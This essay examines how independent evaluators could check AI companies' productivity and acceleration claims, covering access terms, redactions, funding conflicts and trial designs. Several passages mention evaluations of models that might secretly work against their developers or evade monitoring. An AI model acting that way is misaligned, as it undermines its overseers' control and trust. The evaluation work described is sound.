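In late 2024, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released a paper about AI's effect on materials research. According to the paper, a large, unnamed American company had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists, with teams receiving it in random order. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and that their patent filings rose 39%. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work, and newspapers covered it.

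In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the paper's data. It asked for the paper to be removed from a public repository and from consideration at an economics journal. Acemoglu and Autor, who had brought the matter to MIT after a computer scientist questioned the paper, said they had no confidence in it either. MIT didn't publish the details of its investigation, citing privacy rules.

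The paper described a design close to the random rollout that an AI company could run now. A reader judging the paper by its method would have trusted it more than almost any company survey. Its MIT affiliation didn't make it more reliable, because the people who praised the paper hadn't seen the company's records.

AI companies are less likely to invent data, since many employees would know and investors could sue. But a company can still drop inconvenient tasks or misclassify them, much as Anthropic miscounted a survey answer. METR found that mistake in unpublished material, and a university economist working from a company's spreadsheet probably wouldn't find a similar one. An outside evaluator should therefore receive the task list and random assignments as the trial begins, before anyone knows the results, and later compare a sample with the original work records.

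### Who chooses the evidence

An evaluator can ask only for records she knows exist. If the company selects the data, it can leave out a dashboard that shows a smaller gain, and no one outside the company will know. A better arrangement is to give the evaluator an inventory of every productivity measure the company has tried, including those it abandoned, or to let her search internal documents herself.

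Interviews are more credible when the interviewees are chosen at random. If 20% of researchers think that AI hardly helps them, 15 interviewees chosen at random would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If a manager chose the 15, they might include none. Staff also need to speak without their employer listening. In October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews, publish assessments promptly and disclose any redactions or limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

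OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, are stricter about interviews. According to Apollo's account, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

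That rule would exclude some useful evidence about productivity. An employer might hesitate to certify a remark like the one METR heard at Anthropic about colleagues testing far more ideas with AI, and records of experiments would confirm only part of it. But the rule would also keep the company from publishing one employee's mistake as fact.

### Vetoes, redactions and trade secrets

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open. The day after METR published its proposal, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's.

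Reuters describes three tiers of access at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and need no approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can dispute the redactions in public. METR is in the top tier and has similar publishing rights. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

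Under these terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and it must define its redactions narrowly. These terms improve on those for METR's acceleration assessment, which let Anthropic remove anything non-public. In his statement, reprinted by ETV Bharat, McCandlish described that assessment as separate from the embedded evaluators.

The new terms may not produce a more open report on acceleration. Anthropic withholds model architecture even from METR, and it names computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. An evaluator would have to discuss these subjects to explain why models are improving faster, so narrow redactions could remove much of the same evidence as before.

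A good redaction log could reduce the damage by going beyond METR's table of withheld evidence. For each item, it could record whether Anthropic removed a number or a method, whether the item points to a higher or lower estimate, and when the company expects to release it. Training methods become less valuable to rivals as they age, so most redactions could have an end date. The evaluator could also publish two estimates, one from the public evidence and one from all of it. If the public evidence supported 1x to 3x and the full evidence supported 1.5x to 2.5x, readers would know how much of the conclusion they were taking on trust.

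The company should also have to justify keeping something private. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of its February risk report. Without such a judgment, readers can't tell whether a company withheld evidence because it had to or because it was convenient.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, giving her own opinion rather than METR's, argues against relying on evaluators' private judgment at all. She points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies don't make standardized claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She thinks standards can't develop under those conditions unless the evidence is public.

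Her argument applies less to productivity claims, because methods for testing them exist. An auditor can check a claim like "Researchers finish registered tasks in half the time with the new model," and the company can publish anonymized task times without revealing what the tasks were. Her argument is stronger for claims about the pace of model improvement and AI's share in it. METR's team disagreed about the 2x figure, which suggests that outside experts would interpret the evidence in still more ways if they could see it.

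### Funding and publication dates

METR accepts no payment for any of its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for an evaluation led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fee, but it has an interest in Claude's reputation. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant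 business with the companies they assess.

A consulting firm that helps clients adopt Claude gains when clients believe that Claude saves time, so its conflict of interest as an evaluator would matter more for productivity claims than for many safety questions. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Experts raised a further problem with Reuters. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose who evaluates them, so an evaluator who publishes an awkward result may worry about not being invited back. A shared fund would solve this problem if all the companies paid into it and an independent body used it to hire the evaluators.

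The company and the evaluator also need to agree on a publication date in advance. By the time METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey came out in May, Anthropic had published the system card for a stronger model. The contract could require publication within, say, 30 days of the end of data collection. If the company hadn't finished its redactions by then, the evaluator would publish the rest of the report and list the disputed passages.

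### Which arrangements would cover productivity claims

Most of the current arrangements are about safety, and an evaluator who is looking for dangerous behaviour has no particular reason to check a productivity figure:

| Arrangement | Subject | Control over publication | Productivity claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's acceleration assessment of Anthropic | Pace of progress and AI's share in it | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Yes |
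| METR as embedded evaluator at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Narrow redactions, no veto on these findings | Where they affect risk |
| Anthropic's lowest tier | Narrow questions | Anthropic must approve | Only if that is the question |
| OpenAI's first four assessors | Alignment and safeguards | For Apollo, redactions and a rule on interviews | No |
| White House accord | Outside auditors or evaluators | Up to each company and its auditor | Only if the company includes them |

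METR's October proposals come closest to what is needed, because one of them is to analyse how much AI automation is speeding up capability growth inside a developer. That analysis would not cover claims aimed at customers, such as the 67% rise in merged pull requests, unless METR chose to examine them as part of its evidence.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether models could secretly work against the company. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test how well the company monitors its models. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz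 welcomes the programme but argues that it doesn't give evaluators the employee-like access Altman promised. The subjects OpenAI has announced don't include its claim to have built an automated research intern.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for wider access, and its argument also applies to productivity. Outside testers used to see mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release, but some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while staff are using it internally. The model also speeds up research during that period. An evaluator who gets only the finished model can measure its abilities but can't see how researchers use it.

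The White House accord has the widest reach, since leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed it. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary and the companies keep a lot of control over what outsiders investigate. A company could ask its auditor to check productivity figures as a financial auditor checks revenue, confirming that the company defines each number, counts it the same way every quarter and keeps the records. Such an audit would have exposed the undefined "contribution" behind the 90% figure in Anthropic's prospectus, though it wouldn't show whether the code was useful.

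States have also begun to make rules for AI auditing, including an audit law in Illinois and a registry of auditors in California. How far an audit law reaches depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor checking whether Anthropic follows its own safety policy would need to examine acceleration, because the policy has a threshold for it, but would have no reason to look at a figure on a product page. A registry can help companies and regulators find auditors, but being listed doesn't by itself entitle an auditor to see anyone's records.

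### Comparing companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR studied the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. It stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

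A similar exercise on productivity would need a design that separates good models from good staff. Each company could randomly assign its researchers to use either its own newest model or a public model that is the same at every company, and give everyone the same task. In an invented example, the hours would come out like this:

| | With the shared model | With the company's own model | Speedup |
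|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 6 hours | 4 hours | 1.5x |
| Company B | 10 hours | 5 hours | 2x |

If Company A's researchers finish sooner with their own model, but Company B's researchers save more time by switching from a shared model to their own, comparing only the hours with each company's own model would wrongly suggest that Company A gains more from its model. An open-weight model would be the most practical choice for the shared model because each company could run it on its own computers without sending confidential work to a rival.

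Staff at different companies may still have had different amounts of practice with their own models, and a single task can suit one model better than another. The evaluator would reduce the second problem by choosing several tasks and keeping them secret until the day of the test. The companies would also have to agree to a comparison that one of them is bound to lose. A company confident in its model has a reason to volunteer, and once one or two had, the others would find it harder to explain why they had not.
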